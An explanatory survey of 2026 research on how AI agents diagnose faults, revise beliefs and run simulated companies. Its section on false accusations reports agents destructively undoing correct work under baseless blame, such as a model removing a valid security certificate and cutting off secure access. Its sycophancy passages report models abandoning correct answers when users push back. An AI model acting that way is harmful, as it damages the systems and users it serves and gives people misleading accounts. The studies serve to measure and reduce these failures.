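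Agents could have found enough evidence to identify the cause in 53 of the 60 organisms, but they diagnosed about 30% of these, whether or not other faults also fitted the initial readings. The researchers checked this by simulating every possible fault in each organism and every experiment an agent could have run on one component. In 14 organisms, only the true fault fitted the initial readings. In 39, other faults fitted too, but some available experiment could rule each of them out. In the remaining 7, no experiment could rule out every other fault.

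Agents did little to look for evidence that could separate the true fault from a rival. Of the experiments they ran before committing to a diagnosis, 24% could provide such evidence, compared with 19% of experiments chosen at random. But they ran so many experiments that they found it in 91% of the sessions where it was available. They diagnosed only 30% of those sessions correctly. Agents typically ran another 16 experiments after first finding the evidence, so it did not come too late to use.

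"Identifiable" here means identifiable to someone who knows all the weights. The agents did not know them, and several different networks can fit the same limited set of readings, so some of the failures may come from a lack of information.

Failures to diagnose signal faults are harder to excuse in this way. A signal that is always on can look like a gene that is always active, but agents can run a simple test by switching the signal on. If it was already on, nothing should change. Gogleva and colleagues report that in 56 sessions where a signal was at fault, agents ran this test 36 times before their diagnosis. Only one session earned any credit for diagnosis, and it received half credit.

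### The case of gene G008

One session shows how an agent can pass over evidence that counts against its answer.

1. The agent suspected gene G008 and tested it in three directions in experiments 5 to 7.
2. Each time, the reading of one trait was closer to what the true fault predicted than to what a fault in G008 predicted.
3. The agent ran 14 more experiments and then committed to G008.
4. In experiment 22, after its answer was locked, it ran a test that clearly separated the two explanations. A fault in G008 predicted a reading of 0.79, and the agent got 0.60.
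5. Its repair worked anyway.

The early readings favoured the true fault but did not prove it. The researchers' standard for a discriminating test requires the two predictions to differ by more than 0.10, and none of the single-component experiments the agent ran before committing to an answer met it. Four available experiments did, and the agent ran one of them, but only after it could no longer change its answer. This is premature closure, because the agent still had the budget for a decisive test when it committed.

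The case also shows a weakness in the 91% figure. A session counts towards it if the agent ran an experiment that distinguished the true fault from at least one rival, even if the agent eventually chose a different rival.

### Working out what each cause predicts

Gogleva and colleagues took evidence from real sessions and gave models different amounts of help with it to find the step at which agents go wrong. In the easiest task, a model saw two possible causes, the reading each predicted, and the actual reading, and had to say which cause the result supported. Six of the seven models got all 69 items right, and DeepSeek got 97% right. The models were also good at revising a hypothesis that a result contradicted, although DeepSeek abandoned a supported hypothesis in about a quarter of cases.

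The models were much worse at recognising when a result could not distinguish between the two predictions. When the predictions differed by less than the noise, the models correctly answered "undetermined" in only 30% to 53% of cases. They usually chose whichever prediction was slightly closer to the result.

The researchers then gave every model the same 43 complete records of experiments, nearly all from sessions by Opus. They first supplied the two possible causes and the predictions of each, then only the causes, then neither. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the models' own diagnoses of the same organisms in the last column.

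| Model | Causes and predictions given | Causes given | Neither given | Own investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 65 | 58 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58 | 47 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 70 | 49 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 74 | 37 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 91 | 56 | 42 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95 | 51 | 51 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88 | 53 | 77 | 26 |

The models could find the decisive result in a long record when they were given the predictions. Without them, accuracy fell for every model, in some cases almost to the 50% expected from guessing between two causes. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble working out what results to expect from each possible cause. They saw the same drop with records written by Qwen.

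In the invented example, an agent that blames B could discover its mistake from the result of its own repair. If B were stuck at 0, boosting it to 1 would lower the trait to 0.3. The trait actually reads 0.5, which is evidence against the diagnosis, but the agent can notice this only if it has calculated that the trait should be 0.3.

The conclusion needs some caution. The predictions came from a simulation that used the true weights, which no investigator would know. The models also had to answer within 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, which leaves little room to reason through 22 experiments. And Qwen did better with no causes listed (77%) than when choosing between two (53%), which does not fit the idea that the task gets harder each time help is removed. Its 77% score does show that most of the records contained enough information for a diagnosis.

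Poor investigation matters too, at least for the weaker models. GPT-4o diagnosed 9% of these organisms by itself and 37% when it read another model's record, while Opus scored the same in both cases.

### Testing a suspect in both directions

In most successful diagnoses, the agent had pushed the faulty component both up and down. It did this in 156 sessions and was right in 71% of them. In another 156 sessions, it pushed the component in only one direction and was right in 4%. In the remaining 108, it never tested the component and was never right.

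The invented example suggests why this helps. With A stuck at 1, boosting A changes nothing, but blocking it lowers the trait from 0.7 to 0.3. A working gene would respond to both. An agent that only boosts or only blocks A misses half of this pattern.

However, an agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely to test it thoroughly, so the suspicion may explain both the tests and the correct answer. To find out whether the tests themselves help, researchers would have to make agents test the genes they suspect in both directions and see whether diagnosis improves.

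### Good results from a wrong model

Two other simulations also score an agent's result separately from its explanation. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has agents design drones to survive enemy attacks. An agent can test 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a design for a fleet of 1,000, but it can inspect only the drones that come back. In one scenario, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, so most of the survivors have broken antennas. Strengthening the antenna looks sensible but makes the drones less likely to survive.

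Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 30 models, reached an average survival rate of 68%, compared with 52% for random designs and 78% to 85% for the best possible designs. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning in the agent's report. In a harder family of scenarios, only two runs came close to the best possible survival rate, and neither earned causal credit. Language models did the grading and agreed only moderately on the causal criteria, but the designs themselves support the finding that causal reasoning was rare. In one session, Opus 4.5 weakened the antenna and saw 70% of its drones survive, then submitted a design with a stronger antenna. More reasoning did not reliably help GPT-5.5.

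*CausaLab*, a test by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses imaginary crystals with three to seven linked variables, such as temperature and radiation. The agent experiments on one crystal and predicts the frequency of another that obeys the same equations. It also lists which variables it thinks affect which others. The researchers score this list from 0 to 1, deducting for missing and invented links.

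With six variables and only past measurements to study, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of cases but scored 0.47 for the links. With fewer measurements and some experiments of its own, it predicted 80% correctly and scored 0.80. Studying only past measurements therefore gave better predictions but a worse account of how the crystal worked.

Agents in CausaLab also stopped early. Both successful and failed runs left about half of the experiments unused, but the failed runs tended to end with an explanation that contradicted the agent's own data. When Yang and colleagues added a step where the agent checked its explanation against those data, accuracy on crystals with four variables rose from 48% to 60%.

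### Does a diagnosis improve the repair?

A diagnosis can be useful even to someone who cares only about the repair. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues tested this on agents that fix software in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026). Their program, FORECAST, runs failing and passing tests and records where the failing runs differ from the passing ones. It then lists up to ten differences in the order they occur and adds the list, which the researchers call a cause chain, to the bug report.

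One of their examples is a faulty function that should return the middle of three numbers. Both a failing and a passing test reach the line that returns *y*, so that line alone does not explain the failure. The difference is that *y* is smaller than *x* in the failing run and equal to *x* in the passing one.

The researchers gave five repair agents 300 real bug reports from Python projects, with and without cause chains. With the chains, the share of bugs fixed rose from 48.5% to 70.9% using Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 31.2% to 56.1% using Qwen3.5 27B, a smaller open model. Every agent improved with both models. Neither model used extended reasoning.

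The improvement came from the content of the chain. In tests with Qwen3.5 and two of the agents, a chain from a different bug in the same project did not detectably help. The right differences in random order kept about 40% of the gain, and a list of their locations kept about 10%. Giving one agent the output of the failing tests instead of the chain also produced 40% of the gain.

A cause chain shows how failing runs differ from passing ones, but Smytzek and colleagues did not test whether removing a difference would prevent the failure, so a chain is not a proven diagnosis. About half of the chains they inspected included no cause near the fault. The agents seem to have benefited from a clear comparison, much as the models in the LUCA study did when they received the predictions. It is still unclear how a plausible but misleading chain for the same bug would affect the agents.

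The method also needs a test that reproduces the bug. In two samples of 50 fixes that were made with the chains and passed the tests, 7 and 5 fixes missed part of what the developers intended.

### When a workaround is enough

A working repair is often enough. When a server crashes, people normally restart it first and look for the cause afterwards. The agents in LUCA faced no such emergency and had been asked for a diagnosis, so they failed at part of the task. But someone who wanted only healthy traits would have been satisfied with Opus's results on every medium organism. A workaround is also reasonable if the fault is rare, the remedy is easy to apply, and finding the cause would take days.

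A workaround fails when the fault returns, as when a restarted server crashes again the next night. This cannot happen in LUCA, where the organism settles into a steady state and the session ends soon after the repair. Because a compensating repair only has to work once, LUCA shows agents leaving a cause in place but cannot show whether they would keep treating its symptoms. A test for that would have to bring the fault back and record whether the agent repeats its remedy or starts to investigate. LUCA's organisms could be a starting point for such a test.

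A workaround can also have side effects. The wells dug for the Moros led to the loss of their pasture. In the invented example, boosting B corrects the first trait but disturbs any other trait that depends on B. LUCA's repair score counts only the traits that were initially abnormal, so it does not penalize an agent for pushing a healthy trait out of range.

Finally, a workaround can become the fault when conditions change. If gene A recovers while the agent is still boosting B, the trait falls to 0.3. The other two simulations offer some evidence that understanding the mechanism protects against such changes. In CausalGame, some designs achieved 75% to 85% survival in the small trial batches. Their survival in the final fleet was on average 3 points higher than in the trials when the agent had also explained the mechanism, and 4.5 points lower when it had not. Few agents explained the mechanism,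 so Chen and colleagues had little data for this comparison.

In CausaLab, Yang and colleagues added a hidden disturbance that changed after every experiment. GPT-5-mini's usual accuracy on crystals with four variables was 48%. Its accuracy stayed between 40% and 54% when the disturbance could not act directly on the frequency the model had to predict, and fell to between 26% and 40% when it could. They infer that some earlier successes came from an equation that fitted the data without capturing the mechanism, though a disturbed frequency is harder to predict even for an agent that understands the crystal.

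## Do AI agents change their minds when the evidence goes against them?

In LUCA, models usually dropped an explanation when shown in writing what it predicted and what had happened instead. An agent at work rarely gets that comparison in writing, so it has to notice the contradiction itself and decide how much weight to give it. Some agents carry on despite the contradiction, while others break correct work because someone complained.

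An agent can persist in a belief or in a plan, and it can revise the belief while still following the plan. Most studies measure only one of the two, and some measure an earlier step, such as whether the agent looks for contrary evidence.

### The 2-4-6 task

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other triples, learn whether each one followed the rule, and announce their answer at any time. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

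Suppose a player guesses that the rule is "numbers that go up by two" and tries 10, 12, 14. The answer is yes, but it would also be yes under many other rules. The triple 1, 2, 3 is more useful because it doesn't fit the player's guess, so a yes proves the guess wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that only six people got the rule right at their first announcement, and 21 got it right eventually. The six had proposed an average of 1.79 triples that didn't fit their own guess for every one that did, compared with 0.24 for the others.

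Psychologists use the term "confirmation bias" for the habit of looking for support, but Klayman and Ha later pointed out that a test that fits the guess can also refute it. If the player guesses "any increasing numbers" and the real rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but gets the answer "no". Such tests fail to expose a wrong guess only when the real rule is broader than the guess, as Wason's was.

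Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models a version of this game with 80 combinations of a starting triple and a hidden rule. Most of the rules were broad. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess at the rule and proposed a triple. They tested five models that answered directly, including GPT-4o, and six that reasoned first, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven are much older than the best models of late 2026.

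Every model mostly tested triples that fitted its guess, with the share ranging from 58% to 88% across models. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that tried to break their guesses more often tended to find more rules, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% even though it then tried to break its guess much less often.

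The researchers then tried two prompts based on remedies that psychologists had developed for people. In the first, the model had to pick a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. In the second, it had to find two rules at once, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED, so that a "no" became an example of MED. The prompts raised average success in the six reasoning models from 42% to 56%. The average for the other five rose from 19% to 25% with the first prompt but fell to 13% with the second, perhaps because they had no room to work out the second rule.

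Training can make the habit last. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tests it had produced under the opposites prompt, then gave it hard mathematics problems without that prompt. Whenever its answer was wrong, they told it so and let it try again, up to five times. It eventually solved 60% of the AIME 2025 competition problems, up from 33% before training. The larger Qwen3-32B improved too little to rule out chance.

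The number game measures how a model tests a belief before any evidence has refuted it. The mathematics problems do measure revision, but the model was told its answer was wrong only when it was wrong. A model that abandons any answer when asked to would therefore not lose points on this test for doing so.

### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. In a classic 1976 experiment, Barry Staw had people play a financial executive who funds one of two company divisions, sees how it performs, and then divides a further sum between them. Players gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The experiment measures persistence in a plan, since a player can admit that the division is failing and still hope to save it.

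In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to repeat an experiment on escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing choice. The model had $20 million to divide. It gave an average of $4.65 million to a failing division it had chosen itself and $5.18 million to one a predecessor had chosen, so being responsible for the choice slightly reduced its commitment. It gave about $14 million to divisions that had done well, which was a sensible response to the results and the opposite of escalation.

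Two changes to the set-up reversed this. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge and the other advised. In the other variant, the model played an executive who had championed the failing division for 20 years, and it gave that division 69% of the money on average. But this executive also held stock options tied to the division, was getting divorced and had a child's tuition to pay. A model that plays the part well might favour the division because the executive would benefit financially, so the result is poor evidence of escalation.

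Other work also suggests that a model deciding alone is not very prone to this failure. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no effect of past spending on the open model gpt-oss-120B in any of 12 conditions. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, made the opposite mistake and abandoned its goals more often than the task required.

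### Dead ends and wrong suggestions

In an investment story, the model is told plainly that the plan is failing, whereas an agent searching for information has to work out for itself that it is on the wrong track. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested whether newer models persist in a plan and, separately, whether they persist in a belief. The agents searched small collections of invented documents, so they could not answer from memory.

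To test whether an agent would switch plans, the researchers asked a question that took four documents to answer, such as which organisation the curator of a certain event had founded. They gave the agent a history of ten searches that followed the wrong person to the wrong company. Other runs began with ten equally long but irrelevant searches, to separate the effect of the dead end from the effect of a long history. The agent had 12 actions left. The researchers counted it as having switched if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

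The researchers tested beliefs by adding a wrong suggestion to a question. In it, the user named a candidate, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check. The table gives the effect of each treatment in percentage points.

| Model | Fewer runs with a switch after a dead end | Loss of accuracy after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | None |
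| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 | None |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | 21.5 |

Opus 5 was never misled by the user's wrong suggestion, but it was more likely than most to stay on a dead-end path. GPT-5.6 Sol usually left the dead end but often ended up with the user's wrong answer. A score for one kind of persistence is therefore a poor predictor of the other. Whether the history described the dead-end work as the agent's own or someone else's made no detectable difference. This matches the o4-mini result, in which responsibility also had no effect, but differs from Staw's result with people.

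Models given the wrong suggestion went wrong at different stages. The two GPT-5.6 models often failed to find the documents that contradicted it. Qwen3-Next usually found them but often didn't open them. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 opened at least one of them in 68% to 75% of runs, at most 7 percentage points less often than without the suggestion, but still gave more wrong answers than without it. The search tool may partly explain the GPT-5.6 result. It matched keywords, so an agent that searched for the suggested name to check it would mostly get documents containing that name.

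Telling agents to search for evidence against their leading explanation helped some of them. Qwen3-Next opened more of the contrary documents, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. GLM-5 opened hardly any more than before, but its accuracy rose by 30 points. MiniMax M2.5 opened more, and its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Looking at contrary evidence is evidently not enough if an agent then weighs it badly.

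### What agents do with their own results

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents revise their beliefs in longer investigations. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or gpt-oss-120B, all since succeeded by stronger models. The tasks came from eight scientific fields. Some mainly required the agent to carry out a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required it to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify unknown metal ions in a solution.

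The researchers turned a sample of the trajectories into diagrams:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement, a commitment or a final answer, and quoted the words that justified the label.
2. It then drew arrows between related steps. An arrow might show that a test addressed a hypothesis, that a result contradicted it, or that a new hypothesis replaced an old one.
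3. A program searched the diagrams for patterns. A result with no arrow leading to any later step counted as ignored evidence. A contradiction followed by a new hypothesis counted as revision after refutation.

The agents ignored evidence in 68% of trajectories and revised a hypothesis after it was refuted in 26%. In 71%, the agent never revised a hypothesis. Three experts checked 25 trajectories and agreed with 96% of the labels and arrows in them.

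In one run, Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule and obtained a list of 20 candidates that included the correct one. It then guessed structures one at a time without using the list. In another run, GPT-4o mistook a folder named SW for a file. It got three error messages and rewrote its script three times, but still did not question that belief.

These percentages make the problem look worse than it is, because every tool response counted as evidence, even a list of files, and a single unused response put a whole trajectory among the 68% that ignored evidence. That may be why ignored evidence was most common in the procedural tasks, where many responses call for no conclusion. It appeared in 82% of trajectories on those tasks, compared with 60% on the tasks that depended on hypotheses.

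The 26% is a share of all trajectories, including those where nothing contradicted the agent and it had no reason to revise its hypothesis. The ARC-AGI-3 study used a more informative denominator, the number of wrong conclusions, and found that agents corrected about three quarters of them, though only in successful runs. Ríos-García and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 left contradictions unresolved in 23% of trajectories and revised a hypothesis after it was refuted in 41%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 24% and 21%. Sonnet 4.5, the stronger model, may therefore have responded to contradictions more often than it left them unresolved, although one trajectory can contain both patterns. A passage in the appendix gives revision rates of only 4% and 1% for these two models, which fits neither the detailed table nor the overall 26%.

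Better evidence of persistence comes from an experiment in which agents took over failed runs shortly before they ended. When identifying molecules and ions, these agents succeeded at most 12% of the time, compared with 20% to 80% for other attempts at the same tasks. They may have trusted the reasoning they inherited, as an agent may trust a wrong assumption in its own notes. They also had only the resources that the failed run had left, which matters with ions because each experiment consumes some of the sample.

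Agents may revise their beliefs more openly if their harness requires it. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that only planned its work went from hypotheses to tests and results but never stated a belief and updated it. When a protocol required it to record its beliefs, it tied each change in belief to a particular piece of evidence.

### When the familiar diagnosis is wrong

An agent may hold a belief before it sees any evidence, because certain facts usually go together. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can override such a belief. It is named after the Einstellung effect, people's tendency to apply a familiar solution where it no longer fits.

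The researchers wrote 5,383 pairs of patient stories covering 49 diseases. In each pair, the original story points to one disease. The altered story keeps most of the details but replaces the decisive findings, so a different diagnosis is correct. A model falls into the trap if it diagnoses the original correctly and then gives the same diagnosis for the altered story. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and accepted 96% of them.

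| Model | Original story correct (%) | Both stories correct (%) | Fell into the trap, of those with the original correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 15.8 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 11.0 | 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 12.4 | 43.0 |

In more than a third of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the decisive symptoms. In the rest, it mentioned them but analysed them too little or explained them away. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also two of the three models that checked the altered stories, and a story entered the test only if at least two of the three approved it. So the models could often recognise the right diagnosis when someone proposed it, even though they failed to reach it themselves.

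Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models have stronger expectations and so fall into the trap more often. The table gives some support for this, but their other results are mixed. The medical model Baichuan-M2-32B had the highest trap rate, 66%, although it got fewer original stories right than GPT-5. The test was also hard from the start, because the researchers selected cases where two diseases were almost equally likely according to the source data.

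MedEinst measures what a model believes, but not whether it revises that belief over time. The model reads each story separately and in full, so it never commits to a diagnosis and then sees a finding that contradicts it. An agent might do well on these stories and still keep an earlier diagnosis when a new laboratory result counts against it.

### Giving in to a false accusation

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite failure, in which an agent changes correct work without good evidence against it. In each of the 365 tasks, the agent either completes a piece of work correctly or takes over correct work with a record of the reasons for it. Someone then blames that work for a problem it did not cause. The facts that would settle the matter are in a system the agent cannot reach, so it should leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

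In one task, an infrastructure manager blames a website's approved security certificate for a mismatch and asks the agent to resolve it. The certificate lets visitors connect securely, and no replacement is available. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged both points, then removed the certificate, which cut off secure access to the site. Three other models with the same information kept the certificate and asked the provider to check. The researchers measured the damage by replaying 60 connections to the site. All 60 succeed with the certificate in place and fail without it.

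Mao and colleagues tested 14 models from 2026 in the Claude Code harness. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 20%, Grok-4.5 in 27%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48% and MiniMax M2.7 in 60%. Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the harmful change. In 59% of the runs where Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 damaged correct work, the agent had first cited the evidence that the work was correct.

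The benchmark scores belief and action separately, and the two often didn't match. Some agents accepted the blame but left the work unchanged. Others cited the evidence for the work but changed it anyway.

Agents were no better at defending work they had just completed and checked than work they had inherited. They resisted on the basis of evidence 7 percentage points less often, although the average damage was about the same. The safest coding harness depended on the model. Grok-4.5 damaged work in 43% of runs in OpenCode, compared with 27% in Claude Code, while MiniMax-M3 did better outside Claude Code.

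Two kinds of remedy reduced the damage in tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. A written rule against undoing verified work without new evidence that the agent could check in its workspace lowered the share of damaging runs from 42% to 13%. Software that blocked irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be giving in lowered it to 11%. But every accusation in the benchmark was false. If a complaint were justified and the proof lay in another system, the same rule would require the agent to keep faulty work. Mao and colleagues suggest adding justified accusations in future.

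### Real refutations and empty objections

A test has to include both valid refutations and baseless objections to tell a thoughtful agent from a stubborn or compliant one. An agent that ignored all criticism would get a perfect score on the false accusations, and one that changed its answer at every objection would lose nothing on the mathematics retries.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) ran a two-sided test on four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model answered a question correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered wrongly, it received a note with relevant evidence. The models gave up correct answers in 17% to 74% of cases and corrected wrong ones in 54% to 64%. They corrected fewer wrong answers when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

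Models can fail by giving up correct answers or by keeping wrong ones, and training against one failure often made the other worse. After researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure, the rate at which it gave up correct answers on a set of fact-checking questions fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers also fell, by about 50 points. Training on both kinds of case together reduced this trade-off but didn't eliminate it. These models answered single questions, so larger models working as agents may behave differently.

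A final score can hide how many wrong answers a model fixed and how many correct ones it spoiled. In *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026), one form of feedback left 126 of 200 answers correct and another left 125. The model fixed five wrong answers and spoiled three correct ones with the first, but fixed one and spoiled none with the second. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) calls it a "false reversal" when mistaken criticism leads an agent to break something that worked, and a "successful correction" when valid criticism leads it to fix something broken.

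Probability theory gives a standard for how far an agent should move:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of this evidence if it is false)

As an invented example, suppose an agent is 90% sure that its work is correct, which is odds of 9 to 1. It then runs a test that would fail 5% of the time if the work were correct and 80% of the time if it were faulty, and the test fails. The odds become 9 × 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.56 to 1, so the agent should now be 36% sure. If instead a user who asks "are you sure?" after every answer asks it again, the agent should stay at 90%, because the question is equally likely whether the work is correct or faulty.

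Many complaints fall in between. If a manager complains after 30% of correct jobs and 60% of faulty ones, a complaint should lower the agent's confidence that a job is correct from 90% to 82%, which justifies checking again but not deleting anything. An agent should also distinguish evidence against a belief from the loss of evidence for it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) examines the second case. If a source withdraws a report, the agent may have to give up a conclusion without adopting the opposite one, or it may keep the conclusion because other evidence still supports it.

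The agent's next step depends on how serious a mistake would be as well as on its confidence. With the disputed certificate, it should report what it has checked, ask the provider for the missing record and leave the site running in the meantime. If the provider replies that the certificate is invalid, the agent should stop defending it, arrange a replacement and recheck any other work that relied on it.

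## How do AI agents manage simulated companies, economies and ecosystems over long periods?

A company may run for months after a bad decision before it runs out of money, and by then its manager has made many other decisions that could be to blame. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups built simulated firms with delays like these and put AI agents in charge of them for up to 20 simulated years. The simulations have much in common with CHOCO FINE, the simulated chocolate company.

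### A software company for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives agents a fictional company, NovaMind, that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent runs it for 500 simulated days and is scored on the company's cash at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

The simulation advances one week at a time. Before each step, the agent can take any number of actions by writing Python programs that query the company's database and call 34 tools. The database has 19 tables, covering data such as orders, subscriptions, payments and support tickets. The agent can also read social media posts in which customers complain and competitors announce products. It controls prices, discounts, usage limits, product development, computing capacity, customer support, and advertising for each group of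 customers. It negotiates with large customers and can pay for market research, which is the only way to discover some of the 26 customer groups.

The agent cannot see how satisfied customers are, how much they would pay, or when a competitor will improve its product. It receives figures on the state of the economy only after a delay.

Cash is a stock, and the program updates it every day:

cash tomorrow = cash today + subscriptions + in-product advertising − costs

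Fixed rules determine almost everything else. A customer subscribes if the product seems good enough for the price, and a higher price raises the quality that the customer expects. The expected number of new customers in a group comes from a multiplication:

new customers = reputation × room left in the market × season × economy × reaction to the company's posts × surges in demand × (advertising + word of mouth)

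If reputation falls from 1 to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the same advertising brings in a fifth fewer customers.

### How a saving returns as a loss

Costs in CEO-Bench mostly appear at once, while benefits and damage take weeks. Suppose the agent wants to save money on computing.

1. It lowers the usage limit on one subscription plan. Computing costs fall immediately.
2. Customers who need more than the new limit now have a worse product. The agent has no direct measure of this.
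3. On the next billing day, up to a month later, each customer decides whether any plan is still worth its price, and some cancel.
4. The cancellations damage the company's reputation in that customer group, and some of the damage spreads to related groups.
5. Advertising now brings in fewer customers than before.

A manager who notices only the last step may buy more advertising, then buy even more when that doesn't work. This would be symptom-chasing, because it leaves the usage limit unchanged. A competitor's new product could also explain the cancellations by raising all customers' expectations. The agent could distinguish between the two explanations by comparing cancellations on the plan whose limit it changed with those on the plans it didn't change.

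Delays can also make a good decision look bad. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 spent so much on advertising, development and capacity that it had only about $626,000 left on day 30, but it finished with $12.6 million.

### Which companies survived

The July 2026 version of the study covers 16 models, with three runs each. Every run used the same random seed, the number a program uses to generate its chance events.

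| Manager | Bankrupt runs | Final cash in best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12,630,078 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11,313,982 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2,399,209 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,346 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 3 | $70,620 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,260 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | $0 |
| Rule-based program | – | $15,756,408 |

Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy, and only the first three models in the table finished any run with more than they started with. A model's best run can overstate its performance. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies failed at around day 190.

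The rule-based program uses no language model. It sets its prices once, concentrates on one group of customers, spends fixed sums on development and advertising, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. This simple, steady policy beat every agent, but it had two advantages. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions on the same random seed and reported the best, and the program took the most effective advertising channel from the simulator's table, which the agents could not see.

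The standard harness cleared the agent's history every simulated week and kept only a memory file that the agent wrote. When Fable 5 ran in Claude Code instead, and Sol in Codex, both took fewer turns per simulated day and earned less. Chen and colleagues suspect that those harnesses include instructions suited to programming.

### A shop, a finance office, a start-up, a football club and a vending machine

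*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of an online shop, using records of 98,843 real products. The shop buys an item from a supplier only after a customer has ordered it. It therefore pays the supplier at once but doesn't receive the customer's money until some time after delivery. Refunds and bad reviews also arrive late.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduced EnterpriseArena, in which an agent acts as a company's finance chief for 132 months. Each month, the agent must choose between updating the accounts, asking investors or lenders for money, and waiting. Money takes one to six months to arrive. A company with $4 million that loses $1 million a month will fail in the fifth month, but a loan agreed today may not arrive until the sixth. The agent therefore has to ask for money while the company still looks healthy and keep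 track of money that is on its way, much as players of the beer game do with beer.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulates a start-up that takes on jobs for clients. About a third of the clients add work after the agent accepts a job, until the deadline is almost impossible to meet. Nobody tells the agent which clients do this.

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has agents run a football club for 20 simulated years. They buy players without being told the players' true ability, and invest in youth training that takes years to produce results. The club's board can fire the agent. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and a vending machine, finds its own suppliers, and tries to make as much money as it can in a simulated year.

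| Simulation | Time simulated | Models tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MerchantBench | 365 days | 8, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | Best agent's final assets were 27.3% of the human average |
| EnterpriseArena | 132 months | 11 | 16% of runs survived to the end |
| YC-Bench | 1 year | 12, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 5 models made a profit on average |
| FM-Bench | 20 years | 15, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | All finished; the best scored 91 |
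| Vending-Bench 2 | 1 year | Models up to September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra | Best average balance was $15,515 |

For comparison, a program that could see the hidden information in FM-Bench scored 96. Epoch AI, a research group, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in Vending-Bench 2. This figure is calculated, so it doesn't show that any person has earned that much.

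Larger or newer models do not always do better. In EnterpriseArena, a model with 9 billion parameters clearly outperformed a related one with 397 billion. On Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, while its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged $11,182, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

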